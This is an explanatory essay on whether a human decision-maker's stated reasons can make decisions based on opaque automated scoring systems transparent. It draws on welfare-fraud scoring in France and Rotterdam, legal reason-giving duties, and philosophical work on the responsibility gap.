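# Can a human decision-maker make an opaque automated system transparent?

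## What makes an automated decision opaque, and what would make it transparent?

An automated decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, classification or recommendation, which people use to decide something about a person. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sift job applications, courts to weigh bail and parole, and welfare agencies to select claims to check. The people who act on the output often cannot see or follow how the software produced it. A common safeguard is to have a human make the final decision and give reasons for it. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much this safeguard achieves.

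Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office opens a file and sees a fraud-risk score of 87 out of 100. She has to decide whether to stop the payment, and if she stops it, she signs a letter giving the claimant her reasons. The score is the system's output, and the claimant is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The caseworker cannot tell from the file why the score is 87 rather than 40.

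Real agencies work in much this way. Cnaf, the French national fund for family benefits, pays 13.8 million households a month and uses a statistical model to estimate which have probably been overpaid by more than €600 in six months. Staff then decide whom to check. According to Cnaf's press file *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), the model accounted for 6.5 per cent of the 2.5 million checks that staff made in 2024 on documents or in person, or roughly 160,000. Rotterdam relied more heavily on its software. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, a journalistic investigation by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the city between 2017 and 2021 ranked every welfare recipient by a score between 0 and 1 and investigated, on average, the 1,000 highest scorers each year.

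### Three sources of opacity

An automated system is opaque to a person who cannot find out or follow why the software produced its output. Opacity is a relation between a person and a system, as Müller argues in *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), so the same score can be opaque to the claimant and clear to the engineer who built the model.

Most later writers start from *How the Machine "Thinks"*, a 2016 paper by the information scholar Jenna Burrell, which traces opacity to three sources. The first is secrecy, when a company or state agency keeps the workings to itself. The second is lack of technical skill, because most caseworkers, claimants and lawyers have never learned to read code and statistics. The third is the scale and complexity of learned models, in which a computer fits the rules to a large body of past cases instead of a person writing them. All three can affect the same decision.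 The vendor may refuse to show a caseworker the formula, she may be unable to read it if she sees it, and a statistician who can read it might still be unable to tell her why a claimant scored 87.

The remedy depends on the kind of opacity. A court can order a company to open its files, and an agency can hire an expert, but Chesterman, in *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, points out that neither step helps with a model that even the expert cannot follow. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) similarly distinguishes systems that are opaque in practice, because a particular user lacks the means to question them, from systems that are opaque in principle, because no user or developer can understand them.

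Secrecy is the source of opacity that a system's owners could most easily remove. They usually defend it by arguing that claimants would game a system they understood and that the workings are a trade secret, a claim on which courts have had to rule. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, find both arguments weaker than they look. Gaming is harmful only if four conditions hold: the score relies on loose proxies for what the agency wants to know, claimants can change the disclosed factors, they can do so with little effort or expense, and the change leaves their true entitlement the same. A claimant cannot change his child's age to lower his score. However, the newer French model counts how often and by how much people correct the pre-filled income figures in their quarterly declarations downwards, and a claimant could stop making those corrections.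 Gaming is therefore a real concern for only some factors, which is roughly what Cofone and Strandburg conclude. They consider the trade-secret defence weakest where a public agency built the model itself, since the public has already paid for the work and there is no investment to recover in a market.

### Two meanings of "opaque by design"

A system is opaque by design when its opacity results from a choice someone made in building or selling it. The phrase covers two different choices. A vendor may keep a readable formula secret, or a developer may pick a method whose workings people could not follow even if the developer published every line of code. Rudin (2018) makes the same division in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where a black box is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary.

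Rudin considers COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in parole and bail decisions, opaque only because it is secret. Experts designed it by hand from surveys, without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that people could interpret it if its owner released it.

Rotterdam's system, by contrast, was hard to interpret even though Braun and colleagues had nearly everything an outsider could ask for. After long negotiations the city handed over its source code and the trained model file, and it also disclosed the training data by accident. The model uses 315 variables and consists of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts people by their answers to up to nine questions, such as "Is your gender female?", and ends in a number. Each new tree corrects the errors of those before it, and the computer adds up the numbers and scales them into a score. Nobody can tell from that sum why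 a person got a particular score, so the journalists ran experiments. They made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and found that women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. But changing one characteristic affects different people's scores by different amounts, and 315 variables have far too many combinations to test. To study how the variables interact, the team therefore used a few typical profiles, such as a single mother short of money. These experiments are good evidence of how the model treats groups, but they reveal much less about why a particular claimant got his score.

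In France, secrecy was the obstacle, and disclosure removed most of it. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* recounts that the newspaper Le Monde used freedom-of-information law to get the code of three scoring models from 2010 to 2023, and could then analyse them. Cnaf refused to release the code in current use until 15 January 2026, according to *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights group suing to have the system banned. In its observations to the court, La Quadrature du Net (2026) added that Cnaf was still defending the secrecy of its current code before the judges five days later.

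What Cnaf published is a logistic regression, a method that its head of statistics says the agency chose for its readability. One version uses 17 variables and the other 11, among them income relative to the minimum wage and the number of times a household has moved on and off income support. The computer multiplies each variable x by a fixed weight b, adds the results to a constant, and squeezes the total z into the range between 0 and 1:

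z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ, and risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A claimant who knows some mathematics could in principle use the weights and his own file to redo the sum and see which entries raised it. He would then know how the model works, but not whether the weights are fair. La Quadrature du Net raises this objection, arguing that transparency alone is not enough. It cites an internal Cnaf study from 2025 that, it says, recognised discriminatory effects.

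Disclosure can end secrecy, but if the method itself is unreadable, the only full remedy is a different model. Researchers disagree about how much accuracy would be lost. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data that come as tables of meaningful facts. Her example is a model of three rules that uses only age, sex and number of past offences. On records from Broward County, Florida, it made errors at about the same rates as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She concedes that deep learning brings large gains in computer vision, and that readable models take more work and expertise to build. Cofone and Strandburg accept that trade-offs exist but think the loss of accuracy is often small. Benefit records are mostly tables, so welfare agencies probably have a real choice of method. Amsterdam chose differently from Rotterdam. Lighthouse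 Reports found that for its own welfare applications, the city used a method with 15 variables that puts explainability first.

An agency that uses an unreadable model can still publish what it set the model to predict, what data went into it and how its errors are distributed. Cofone, in *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, illustrates this with nH Predict, a tool that forecast how long elderly American patients would need care after leaving hospital and so helped to determine how long their insurer would pay. According to a lawsuit, about nine in ten of the appeals against its denials succeeded, while fewer than one patient in five hundred appealed. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who do not, so one cannot infer that nine in ten of all denials were wrong. Still, those two numbers would have given a regulator grounds to look further without revealing any code.

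### Where the human being stands

No output becomes a decision until the caseworker signs it, so engineers and lawyers call her a human in the loop. A human on the loop watches a running system and can step in, but need not act in each case. People use the two terms loosely, but Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them by the human's causal role. A human in the loop is constitutive, meaning that the process yields no decision without her contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, meaning that the process yields decisions without her, but she can prevent or change them. Baum and Laux compare a human in the loop to a gate and a human on the loop to a switch.

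A small change in the office software can turn the caseworker from a gate into a switch. She is a gate if the system stops the payment only once she approves, but a switch if it stops the payment automatically after two days unless she objects. She sees the same score in both cases.

Baum and Laux count a person whose sign-off is mandatory as in the loop, however routine the sign-off has become. A caseworker who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day without opening a file is still constitutive, because the term describes only her causal position, not whether she thought. Whether someone is constitutive also depends on which process is meant. Cnaf stresses that the decision to check a household "reste humaine" (remains human). That may be right for that decision, since its inspectors also use other information, but no inspector takes part in producing the scores. In Rotterdam, the ranking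 determined whose file reached an investigator in the first place.

To test how far the person's thinking is her own, Baum and Laux also ask whether she could have formed the same judgment by independent means. Their example of someone who could is a judge who weighs a risk score alongside legal reasoning and impressions of the case. The caseworker is formally in that position, but whether she is in practice depends a good deal on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence points against it.

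### Transparency of the system and of the decision

System transparency means being able to know why the software produced its output. Decision transparency means being able to know why the caseworker or her office decided as they did, including what part the output played. Either can exist without the other. If the model's weights are published, the claimant can learn why he scored 87 but still not know whether the score influenced the caseworker. If she could show that she had ignored the score, how the model works would hardly matter to her decision.

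According to Cofone, the medical news outlet STAT found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of nH Predict's predictions. The tool's owner described it as a "care-support tool", which suggests that clinical staff were free to disagree with it. Anyone who wants to know why patients lost their coverage needs to know about the target, but even perfectly readable code would not have revealed it.

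A claimant who asks "why?" may want a causal explanation or a justification. A causal explanation describes what actually produced an output or a decision. A justification gives reasons that show the decision to be right or permitted, whether or not those reasons produced it. Müller holds that someone who asks a decision-maker this question wants a justification, not only a causal explanation. He follows the philosophers Durán and Formanek, who in 2018 revised an older definition of opacity to say that a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of its justification. Confusing the two causes problems, as in a rationalisation, where someone offers a justification as the cause of a decision that in fact had another cause.

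Suppose the caseworker's letter says she stopped the payment because of undeclared earnings from a weekend job, and the earnings are real. She could have reached the decision in three ways, and the claimant would get the same letter each time. She may have come across the earnings in the file and would have stopped the payment whether the score was 12 or 87. In that case, her letter gives both the cause of the decision and its justification. Or the score may have made her search a file she would otherwise have passed over, and the earnings settled the matter. The letter is then true but leaves out why she was looking, and another claimant with the same weekend job and a low score keeps his money. Or she may have made up her mind on seeing 87 and searched the file afterwards for a reason to write down. That reason is a rationalisation, although the earnings may justify the decision in law.

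### Transparent to whom?

The caseworker, the claimant and a court each need different information. Before she decides, the caseworker needs to know what the score includes and omits, because otherwise she cannot weigh it against the file. If the vendor supplies an automatic explanation with each score, its usefulness to her depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely it matches what the model does.

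The claimant needs to know whether the decision rests on a wrong figure, a wrong rule or an unfounded suspicion, so that he can contest it. Often his difficulty is what Müller calls shallow opacity, where the agency tells him only that the system has decided, although it could find out the reasons. The agency could fix this by telling him the reasons, but it cannot do so if its own analysts do not know them.

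A court can review the decision later and compel answers. It can ask whether the decision was lawful and whether the reasons in the letter were the ones the caseworker acted on. If accountability means having to explain and justify a decision on demand, with consequences if the answer fails, the court is where it takes effect. The court's expert may be satisfied by source code that means nothing to the claimant, while a letter the claimant finds clear may not show the court whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Cofone and Strandburg, who also count the general public and commercial competitors as audiences, therefore recommend disclosing different things to different people.

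*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes relying mainly on letters that give reasons for decisions. It treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy but does not require that anyone be able to dissect every output. Where explaining each decision is not feasible, it instead accepts published principles for the whole system, short, plain-language letters when the consequences are serious, and a predictable way to have the decision reviewed. Müller also describes the present aim as enabling people who use AI to explain their own decisions, and does not expect the software to explain itself.

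Some argue that the caseworker's signed reasons make the decision transparent, much as a human official's reasons did before scores were used. Their opponents answer that those reasons may hide what caused the decision.

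## Why might a human's own reasons be enough?

Officials gave reasons for their decisions long before they had scores to look at, and nobody expected those reasons to include a description of the official's brain. People who think the caseworker's signed letter is enough build on that observation. Their argument has four steps:

1. When law or morality requires an official to explain a decision, it requires a justification: the rule, the facts and the link between them. It does not require a report of what went on in her brain.
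2. An official who adopts the output of an opaque system can give such a justification.
3. An ordinary human decision counts as transparent once the official has given one.
4. So a decision based on an opaque output is as transparent as an ordinary human decision, provided that an official adopts the output and justifies the result.

The conclusion follows only if "justification" means the same thing throughout. In the first step, it means reasons that show the decision to be lawful or right. In the third, many people would assume it also means that the official acted on those reasons, and most of the dispute is about that assumption.

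*Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, notes that the need for a rationale puts a human in the loop and so reduces the savings that advocates of automation had hoped for. If the four steps hold, an agency can at least still use an opaque model and meet its duty to explain by paying someone to write the letters.

### The legal duty to explain

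*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) defends the first step in detail, using the Danish example of "Parent A", who cares for a sick child at home. Danish municipalities must compensate such a parent for lost earnings if the child's illness is serious, chronic or long-term. If the municipality refuses because it does not consider the illness serious, its letter should name the legislation, state the important facts and explain how it applied the law to them, including any point of interpretation or discretion that mattered to the decision.

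No municipality has ever had to add an account of the caseworker's neurons, upbringing or training. Olsen and colleagues infer that it need not add an account of an algorithm's mathematics either, if software drafted the refusal. Such an account could be accurate in every detail and still fail to connect the decision to the law, which is what Parent A needs in order to appeal. They support algorithmic transparency as a general aim, but they deny that an agency must achieve it before it may use the software. They would apply the existing human standard, neither stricter nor looser, and the agency would remain responsible for the decision and answerable for it in ordinary language. (What a person has to know to bear that responsibility is a separate question.)

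The argument relies heavily on the comparison with the brain, but the comparison is not quite right. By Olsen and colleagues' own account, Danish law requires more than a reason that fits the decision. The explanation must be truthful and set out the grounds that led to the decision, including the facts that had a considerable influence and, where the municipality had discretion, the main considerations that decided the matter. In one case, a municipality refused to continue paying compensation to a man who was too ill to work, citing a new declaration from his doctor. The parliamentary ombudsman criticised the municipality for not explaining which part of the declaration had led to the refusal.

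The ombudsman was asking about causes at a level between the official's brain activity and a bare justification of the decision. Questions at this level are about what the official took into account and which factor was decisive. The score belongs at this level because it is a piece of information the caseworker had, much like an anonymous tip. One doesn't need neuroscience to ask whether she relied on either.

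A municipality could meet this demand by disclosing what part the score played without disclosing the algorithm. That may be enough to explain a decision to open a file. The municipality can say that a program ranked the file highly and that an inspector then examined it and found undeclared earnings. But where the score helped to decide the outcome, "the program rated you 87 and we cannot tell you why" is honest but does little to justify the decision. The difficulty then moves to the second step.

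### What reason-giving achieves

One might defend the second step by asking why institutions want reasons. In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) argues that legal systems require reasons precisely because people are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, so she thinks the common retort that human decision-makers are black boxes too misses the point. No one expects an official to describe her thought processes accurately. In a large agency, a decision often doesn't come from one person's thinking, since a legislature sets the goals, other officials turn them into criteria, and caseworkers apply the criteria.

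Strandburg writes mainly about the officials who make the rules, but much of what she describes also applies to the caseworker. Having to explain a conclusion tends to expose gaps and inconsistencies in it. The prospect of criticism discourages sloppiness and makes deliberate bias harder to hide. She quotes a commentator's remark that "hypocrisy has a civilising force". Reasons also let superiors and courts check whether staff are pursuing the goals set for them, and they help a divided organisation coordinate its work. Giving reasons also expresses a kind of respect. Strandburg cites the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw, for whom a person subject to unreasoned authority is "a mere object of the law or political power".

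Several of these benefits remain even if the stated reasons did not cause the decision. A caseworker who must justify her decision in a letter cannot stop a payment solely because the system gave the claimant a score of 87. She has to find a lawful ground in the file, and if there is none, the claimant keeps his money. The duty to justify therefore protects people against whom the agency has only a score. It does much less for people whose files contain some lawful ground for action, since which of them lose their money can still depend on the score.

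Strandburg also identifies a problem that a well-written letter cannot solve. An adjudicator can apply a fixed blood-alcohol limit for drivers without understanding why it was set at that level, but a judge cannot sensibly decide whether to depart from a recommended sentence without understanding the basis for the recommendation. The caseworker is usually in the judge's position. Suppose she learns that the claimant sent his forms in late because he was in hospital. If lateness raised his score, she should discount the score; if the model does not use lateness, she should not adjust it. She does not know which is true, so she cannot tell how to combine the score with the file, although she can still write a letter that cites the rule on late forms.

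One of Strandburg's examples shows how an error can pass through such a letter unnoticed. Researchers trained several models on the same hospital records to sort pneumonia patients by risk. An opaque model performed very well in testing. A less accurate but readable one treated asthma as a sign of low risk. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had routinely sent patients with asthma to intensive care, where they did well. The opaque model had presumably learned the same pattern. A doctor who followed it and sent an asthmatic patient home could have recorded ordinary medical reasons, and nobody reading them would have found the mistake.

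Strandburg does not conclude that agencies should never use such models. Besides disclosing the model's target, data and test results, an agency can explain which criteria it has automated and how staff should combine the output with other information. These are reasons for relying on the score, and they may be good ones. But the people who know them are those who chose and tested the model, and a caseworker can pass them on only if someone has told her. So the second step may be true of the agency but not of the person who signs.

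### The judicial hunch

Philosophers of science have long distinguished how a scientist arrives at an idea from how she shows that it is right. They call the first the context of discovery and the second the context of justification. A chemist may get a formula from a dream, but her colleagues will care only whether experiments support it.

Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described doing something similar in a 1929 essay, *The Judgment Intuitive*. After going through all the material in a case, he would brood over it and wait for a hunch about the right result. He set out the orderly reasoning later, in the written opinion. He thought that good judges worked this way. If a judge may start from a hunch and justify it afterwards, perhaps a caseworker may start from a score. She could treat the 87 as a hunch from outside her own head, test it against the law and the file, and sign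 only if they support it.

The argument is perhaps most attractive in this form, and it has considerable force where the test is a real one. But it calls for caution, because the score and Hutcheson's hunch have different sources. Hutcheson formed his hunch after studying the case, from the same evidence his opinion would discuss, so a lawyer who undermined that evidence had some hope of changing the hunch too. The score comes from patterns in other people's records and may depend on variables that no lawful letter could mention, so attacking the letter's reasons would not change the score.

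The other reason is that legal justification is often a weaker test than a laboratory experiment. An experiment can show that the chemist's formula is wrong, but the law frequently permits more than one outcome, so an official could have written an equally sound letter for a different decision. If the rules allow the caseworker either to stop the payment or to send a warning, a correct justification for stopping it does not explain why she chose that option. The wider her discretion, the more of the decision the score can determine without anyone seeing its effect.

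The claimant lacks what Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls an aligned explanation, which is a causal explanation and a justification that match. People who ask why a court decided as it did want one so that they can be sure the justification does not conceal an illicit reason. Opaque software cannot give aligned explanations, but Cox argues that judges often fail to give them too, even when they are honest, unbiased and well aware of their reasons.

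The difficulty arises from what philosophers call normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what one ought to do, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts. A case with invented numbers shows how it can separate a judge's reasons from the opinion. A judge is 60 per cent confident that a statute allows an agency to cut off a family's benefits, and 40 per cent confident that it does not. The judge also believes that cutting the family off wrongly would be five times as bad as paying it wrongly. If the harm of a wrongful payment is 1, the expected harms are:

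cutting off: 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

paying: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

A judge who weighs the stakes rules for the family. In the opinion, the judge will then probably argue that the statute protects the family, despite thinking that it probably doesn't. The opinion omits the judge's real reason, which is a combination of doubt and the cost of error. Cox infers that the demand for an aligned explanation, whatever its merits, gives no reason to prefer even a well-behaved human judge to a machine.

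That is a serious blow to anyone who thinks human decisions are transparent by nature. It gives less help to the four-step argument, because it attacks the third step along with the humanist's case. If ordinary judicial opinions are not aligned, then a letter that is only as good as an ordinary opinion may not be transparent either. There is also a difference in what the two officials could tell us if pressed. The judge in the example left out something the judge knew. The caseworker can admit that she relied on the score, but she has nothing to add about why it was 87. (Psychologists have found that people often misreport their own reasons, which narrows this difference but does not remove it.)

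### One standard for people and software?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, doubt that any official can say exactly why she acted, although critics of opaque software tend to compare it with an official who can. A human credit checker may make up much of his mind in the first few seconds, based on the applicant's clothes and grooming. In common-law systems, a judge who has settled on a fair result without a precedent to support it may search the case law until he finds something that does. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, and often allow only narrow challenges to judicial discretion. Even a judge who states how much weight she gave each factor cannot say how her brain arrived at those weights.

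Yet some regulators have asked for much more from machines. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues regard this as a double standard that could keep useful systems out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

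Zerilli and colleagues base their positive proposal on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining behaviour. One can describe a thing's physical make-up, how its parts are designed to work together, or the beliefs and desires behind what it does, which Dennett called the intentional level. An intentional explanation might be that Mary stays at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. For almost every practical purpose, that explanation is better than a description of her brain states. Zerilli and colleagues want explanations of automated decisions at roughly the same level, for instance which factors counted and how much, rather than a description of the network's connections.

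Zerilli and colleagues ask for explanations of the software's output. They do not claim that a human signature can replace such an explanation, so they support the first step of the argument much more than the second. An explanation at Dennett's third level also has to be true of the person. If Mary stayed in to avoid a former boyfriend, the story about the house is wrong, however sensible it sounds. Similarly, if the caseworker stopped the payment because she saw the score of 87 and trusted it, the correct everyday explanation includes that trust. A letter that leaves it out is incomplete, and we can tell this without examining the model.

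Zerilli and colleagues concede that the reasons people state can hide their real ones. They use this to argue that people are no better than machines, but it could equally show that people's reasons were never good enough. A reformer could accept all their evidence and still demand more from officials.

They also answer several defences of a stricter standard for software. One is that a single algorithm may make decisions that affect millions of people. They reply that a supreme court does so too, and that the standard should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They reply that people need the threat of punishment only because they have motives that can lead them to decide badly. They do accept that if software became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, a stricter standard would probably be justified to get the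 best out of it.

In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied directly, defending a double standard. They specify two kinds of situation in which people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. The supreme court example suggests one reason for such a view. A supreme court's decisions reach millions of people, but it publishes its reasoning, so lawyers can read a bad rule, predict where it will do harm and argue against it. If an unreadable model contains a bad rule, every office that uses the model applies that rule, and no one can read it.

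Familiarity also matters. Brożek (2023), in *The black box problem revisited*, divides the complaint about black boxes into four: that the systems are opaque, that they are strange, that they are unpredictable, and that they cannot justify their results. Brożek dismisses the complaints about opacity and justification but takes strangeness and unpredictability more seriously. That seems a fair account of why the human black box worries people less. A claimant does not know what is going on in the caseworker's head, but he has lived among people all his life and knows that they get tired, dislike a face or hurry before lunch. He can look for signs of these failings and complain about them. He has no such experience of a model that has learned to treat asthma as a favourable sign. Even if the caseworker and the model are equally opaque, he is less able to protect himself against the model's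 errors, and on this point the defenders of a double standard have the stronger argument.

### The administrative Turing test

Olsen and colleagues accept that an agency should have to prove its software good enough, and they propose a method based on Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In their "administrative Turing test", the agency selects a share of its cases, say 10 per cent, and gives each one to both a caseworker and an algorithm trained on past decisions. Each drafts a decision with reasons. The agency puts both drafts into a standard format, so that style does not reveal the author, and sends them to a second official. Without knowing who wrote which, she bases the final decision on the draft that argues the case more convincingly and gives the citizen a satisfactory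 explanation. The agency then adds her final version to the algorithm's training data.

To keep the software up to date, a companion scheme would randomly assign perhaps 80 per cent of the office's cases to the algorithm for drafting and 20 per cent to people, and an official would finalise all of them. Without the drafts written by people, the system would either learn from its own drafts or keep relying on an ageing set of decisions. Either way, it could not follow a change in practice, such as doctors recognising a new illness.

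The proposal is slightly inconsistent about what counts as passing. At one point Olsen and colleagues would allow algorithmic decisions only if a caseworker cannot immediately tell them from human ones. In the procedure they describe, however, the official chooses the better draft and doesn't have to guess who wrote it. The second criterion is more useful. An office with 5,000 cases a year would get 500 pairs of drafts, and if the drafts were equally good, either side would rarely win more than about 54 per cent of the comparisons by chance. A steady preference above that level would suggest that one side's drafts were better.

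It would mean that one side writes better reasons. Olsen and colleagues themselves warn that an algorithm may rely on the applicant's sex or income, or even on a characteristic use of punctuation in the case notes. Software that refused Parent A because of the punctuation and then drafted an impeccable letter about the seriousness of the illness would do well in the test. But because person and machine work on the same files, the office could still expose the problem by comparing their outcomes over hundreds of cases to see whether the software refused one group more often. That comparison may be the most valuable part of the scheme, and it does not depend on anybody finding the letters convincing.

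Olsen and colleagues anticipate the worry that officials will rubber-stamp the drafts. They answer that rubber-stamping does harm only if the drafts are legally worse than what people would have written, and they compare the official to a translator who corrects a version from Google Translate. Nobody thinks less of the finished translation because the program's workings are secret. The comparison suits Parent A's case fairly well, since the official can check the draft against the statute and the medical records, as a translator checks hers against the original. It does not suit the fraud score, which predicts that a claimant has probably been overpaid, because the official has no original to check that prediction against until someone investigates. If the agency acts on the prediction before then, she cannot correct it as a translator would.

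*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) returns to the test with some caveats. The test fits only the small set of decisions that officials make in large numbers, on paper and with close attention to earlier cases, such as land-use disputes or applications for certain benefits. It also takes the explanations that agencies give today as its benchmark, so if those are too thin, it may keep them that way. The benchmark is not high, since Slosser describes the usual refusal letter as standard text with a statement that the applicant did not meet the criteria, "or some similarly vague language".

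This standard has also become easier to meet. AUSPUBLAW points out that generative AI, which is good at imitating the wording of similar past rulings, may take over the writing of justifications too. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* rejects the objection that software cannot explain a decision in law because it has no motives. If that is right, the four-step argument has a problem, because anyone or anything could write an adequate justification, and the human who was supposed to make the decision transparent would add only a signature. For the signature to matter, the signer must be vouching for something beyond the text, most obviously that she acted on the reasons it gives.

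### What the claimant can do with the reasons

A claimant usually reads the reasons in order to act on them. The man with the undeclared weekend job, for example, reads that his payment has stopped because of the earnings, so he gives up the job, sends in corrected forms and applies again. This should work if the earnings caused the decision. But if the caseworker acted on the score, and the score was high because of his rent, his age and the number of times he had moved on and off support, it will still be high when he reapplies. The next caseworker sees a score of 85, looks through the file and refuses him because of a missing signature. Both refusal letters are accurate and lawful, but giving up the job did not get his payment back.

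The man needs to know whether the decision would have been different without the fault that the caseworker named. A justification shows only that the fault was legally sufficient for stopping the payment, which might have stopped anyway. The philosopher Bram Vaassen makes a more general objection in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022). He argues that people need causal explanations to know what to change, so opaque algorithms that help to make life-changing decisions can prevent them from shaping their lives according to their own goals. A defender of the four steps might reply that human officials have always been able to send a claimant round in circles. That is true, and people call it bad faith when they notice, but here it can happen although both caseworkers mean well and neither knows why the man keeps scoring so high.

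Mashaw's point about respect also applies here. An official who gives reasons treats the claimant as someone who can understand them, dispute them and act on them. She cannot do this for any part of the decision that an inscrutable prediction has settled, because she does not understand that part either. In one office this is an occasional injustice. If it became the normal way of running a state, officials and citizens would gradually understand less of why the state treats people as it does, even though officials would still be recording reasons.

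Many claimants might nevertheless be content. Zerilli and colleagues note that knowing the reasons for a decision, even in rough outline, can give people confidence that those in charge acted fairly. That is a real benefit, and agencies have good reason to want it. But this confidence is poor evidence about what caused the decision, because claimants see only the letter. Slosser remarks that standard wording may satisfy someone who believes a fair-minded person made the decision, but may not if a machine reproduces it verbatim. Since the wording is the same, the difference in satisfaction must come from what the reader believes about its author. Even if nearly all claimants in a survey said they felt fairly treated, that would not show whether any of their letters gave the true reason. To find out, someone would have to give the caseworker the same file with a different score and see whether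 she still stopped the payment.

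## What must a person know about the software to answer for the decision?

Whether a caseworker deserves blame for a wrong decision depends partly on what she could have known about the software's score. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) argues that she often cannot deserve it unless she has an explanation of the software's output. The paper defines responsibility as deserving praise or blame, so that a person harmed by the decision has good reason to be angry and to demand an apology. It distinguishes this from answerability, which requires only that someone can state her reasons for acting.

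### The responsibility gap

In their example, Herbert is a manager who has to fill an important post, and April, a Black woman, applies for it. If Herbert turns her down because of her race and sex, he is plainly to blame. Now suppose the company uses software to sort the applicants, and it ranks April last and rejects her, perhaps also because of her race and sex. April has suffered discrimination, but no person excluded her. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap in 2004.

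Baum and colleagues give two reasons for closing the gap. The first is that people who can expect blame have an incentive to be careful. The second is justice, which they illustrate by comparing April with Berta, the victim of a natural disaster. If the gap stays open, neither woman can blame anyone, so both are in the same moral position. That seems wrong, because many people helped to build and install the system that harmed April.

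A developer or buyer of the software might be indirectly responsible for a harm, meaning that she is to blame for something earlier that led to it, such as careless testing. But when a driverless car kills a pedestrian, the carmaker, the sensor supplier and the company running the car can all blame one another, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The particular error may also have been impossible to foresee. Developers often have no data on applicants' sexual orientation, for example, so they cannot easily test for bias against gay applicants. And the system may be the least biased that anyone could build, in which case its makers did nothing wrong even though it still treats a few people unfairly.

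A human in the loop avoids these difficulties because she sees the output and makes the decision herself. Baum and colleagues allow exceptions for film recommendations, which matter too little to justify the effort, and for cars about to crash, when there may be no time to hand over control. In other cases they want a person to make the decision, but they regard her only as a candidate for responsibility, because she also has to know what she is doing.

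### The epistemic condition

Many philosophers accept an epistemic condition on responsibility, under which a person is directly responsible for an action only if she knows, or is in a position to know, what she is doing, including the action's likely consequences and moral significance. Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light and, through a fault she could not have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Her single movement can be described in several ways, and she is responsible for it as flipping a switch and as turning on a light, but not as electrocuting her neighbour. So whether Herbert is responsible for his decision depends on how we describe it.

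In the first version of the case, Herbert makes the final decision but gets no explanation of the system's advice. The system recommends rejecting April because it is biased against Black women. Because the system is accredited, Herbert reasonably believes that it has no such bias, and he follows the advice. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not responsible for the discrimination, and not indirectly responsible either, since his ignorance is not his fault. April therefore has nobody to blame for the wrong she has suffered, even though the company had a person make the final decision.

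An explanation could change this. If it named April's race, Herbert would know at once. It would more probably mention her college, her hobbies and her zip code, and he might notice that the college is historically Black and the neighbourhood is mostly Black. He could then check how the system rated similar applicants from elsewhere. He might still be unsure, but he would be in a position to know that following the advice could well be discriminatory.

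Much depends on Herbert being unaware that the software might be biased. A manager who has heard that hiring software can be biased knows that he is taking a risk, even if he cannot tell which applicants it affects. He would be responsible for his act under the description "letting a system he could not check decide April's application", but not under the description "knowingly discriminating against April". The same goes for a caseworker who stops a payment because of a score she cannot explain. Relying on that score is a lesser fault than the one the claimant complains of, but she can know that she is committing it without understanding the model at all.

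A problem with the epistemic condition is that, if ignorance excuses people, an employer can shield its staff from blame by telling them as little as possible.

In the second version, Herbert has reviewed the ten best applications himself and ranked April in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. The system leaves her out of its top three. Herbert's reasons are good but not conclusive, so he would change his mind if he learned that the system had detected something important. It may have detected that people with exactly this combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, or it may have a bug or a bias against women of colour. Without an explanation, he cannot tell these possibilities apart.

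Whatever Herbert does now is arbitrary. He may wrong April by dropping her or harm the company by keeping her. Baum and colleagues add that even if he wanted to harm the company, he would not know which choice would do it. They infer that he cannot use the decision to pursue his own aims and is therefore not directly responsible for it.

One argument poses a dilemma for anyone who pairs a person with an unexplained system. If the two agree, or the person's own reasons are conclusive, the system adds nothing. If they disagree and the person might be wrong, the system could help, but she no longer knows what she is doing when she decides.

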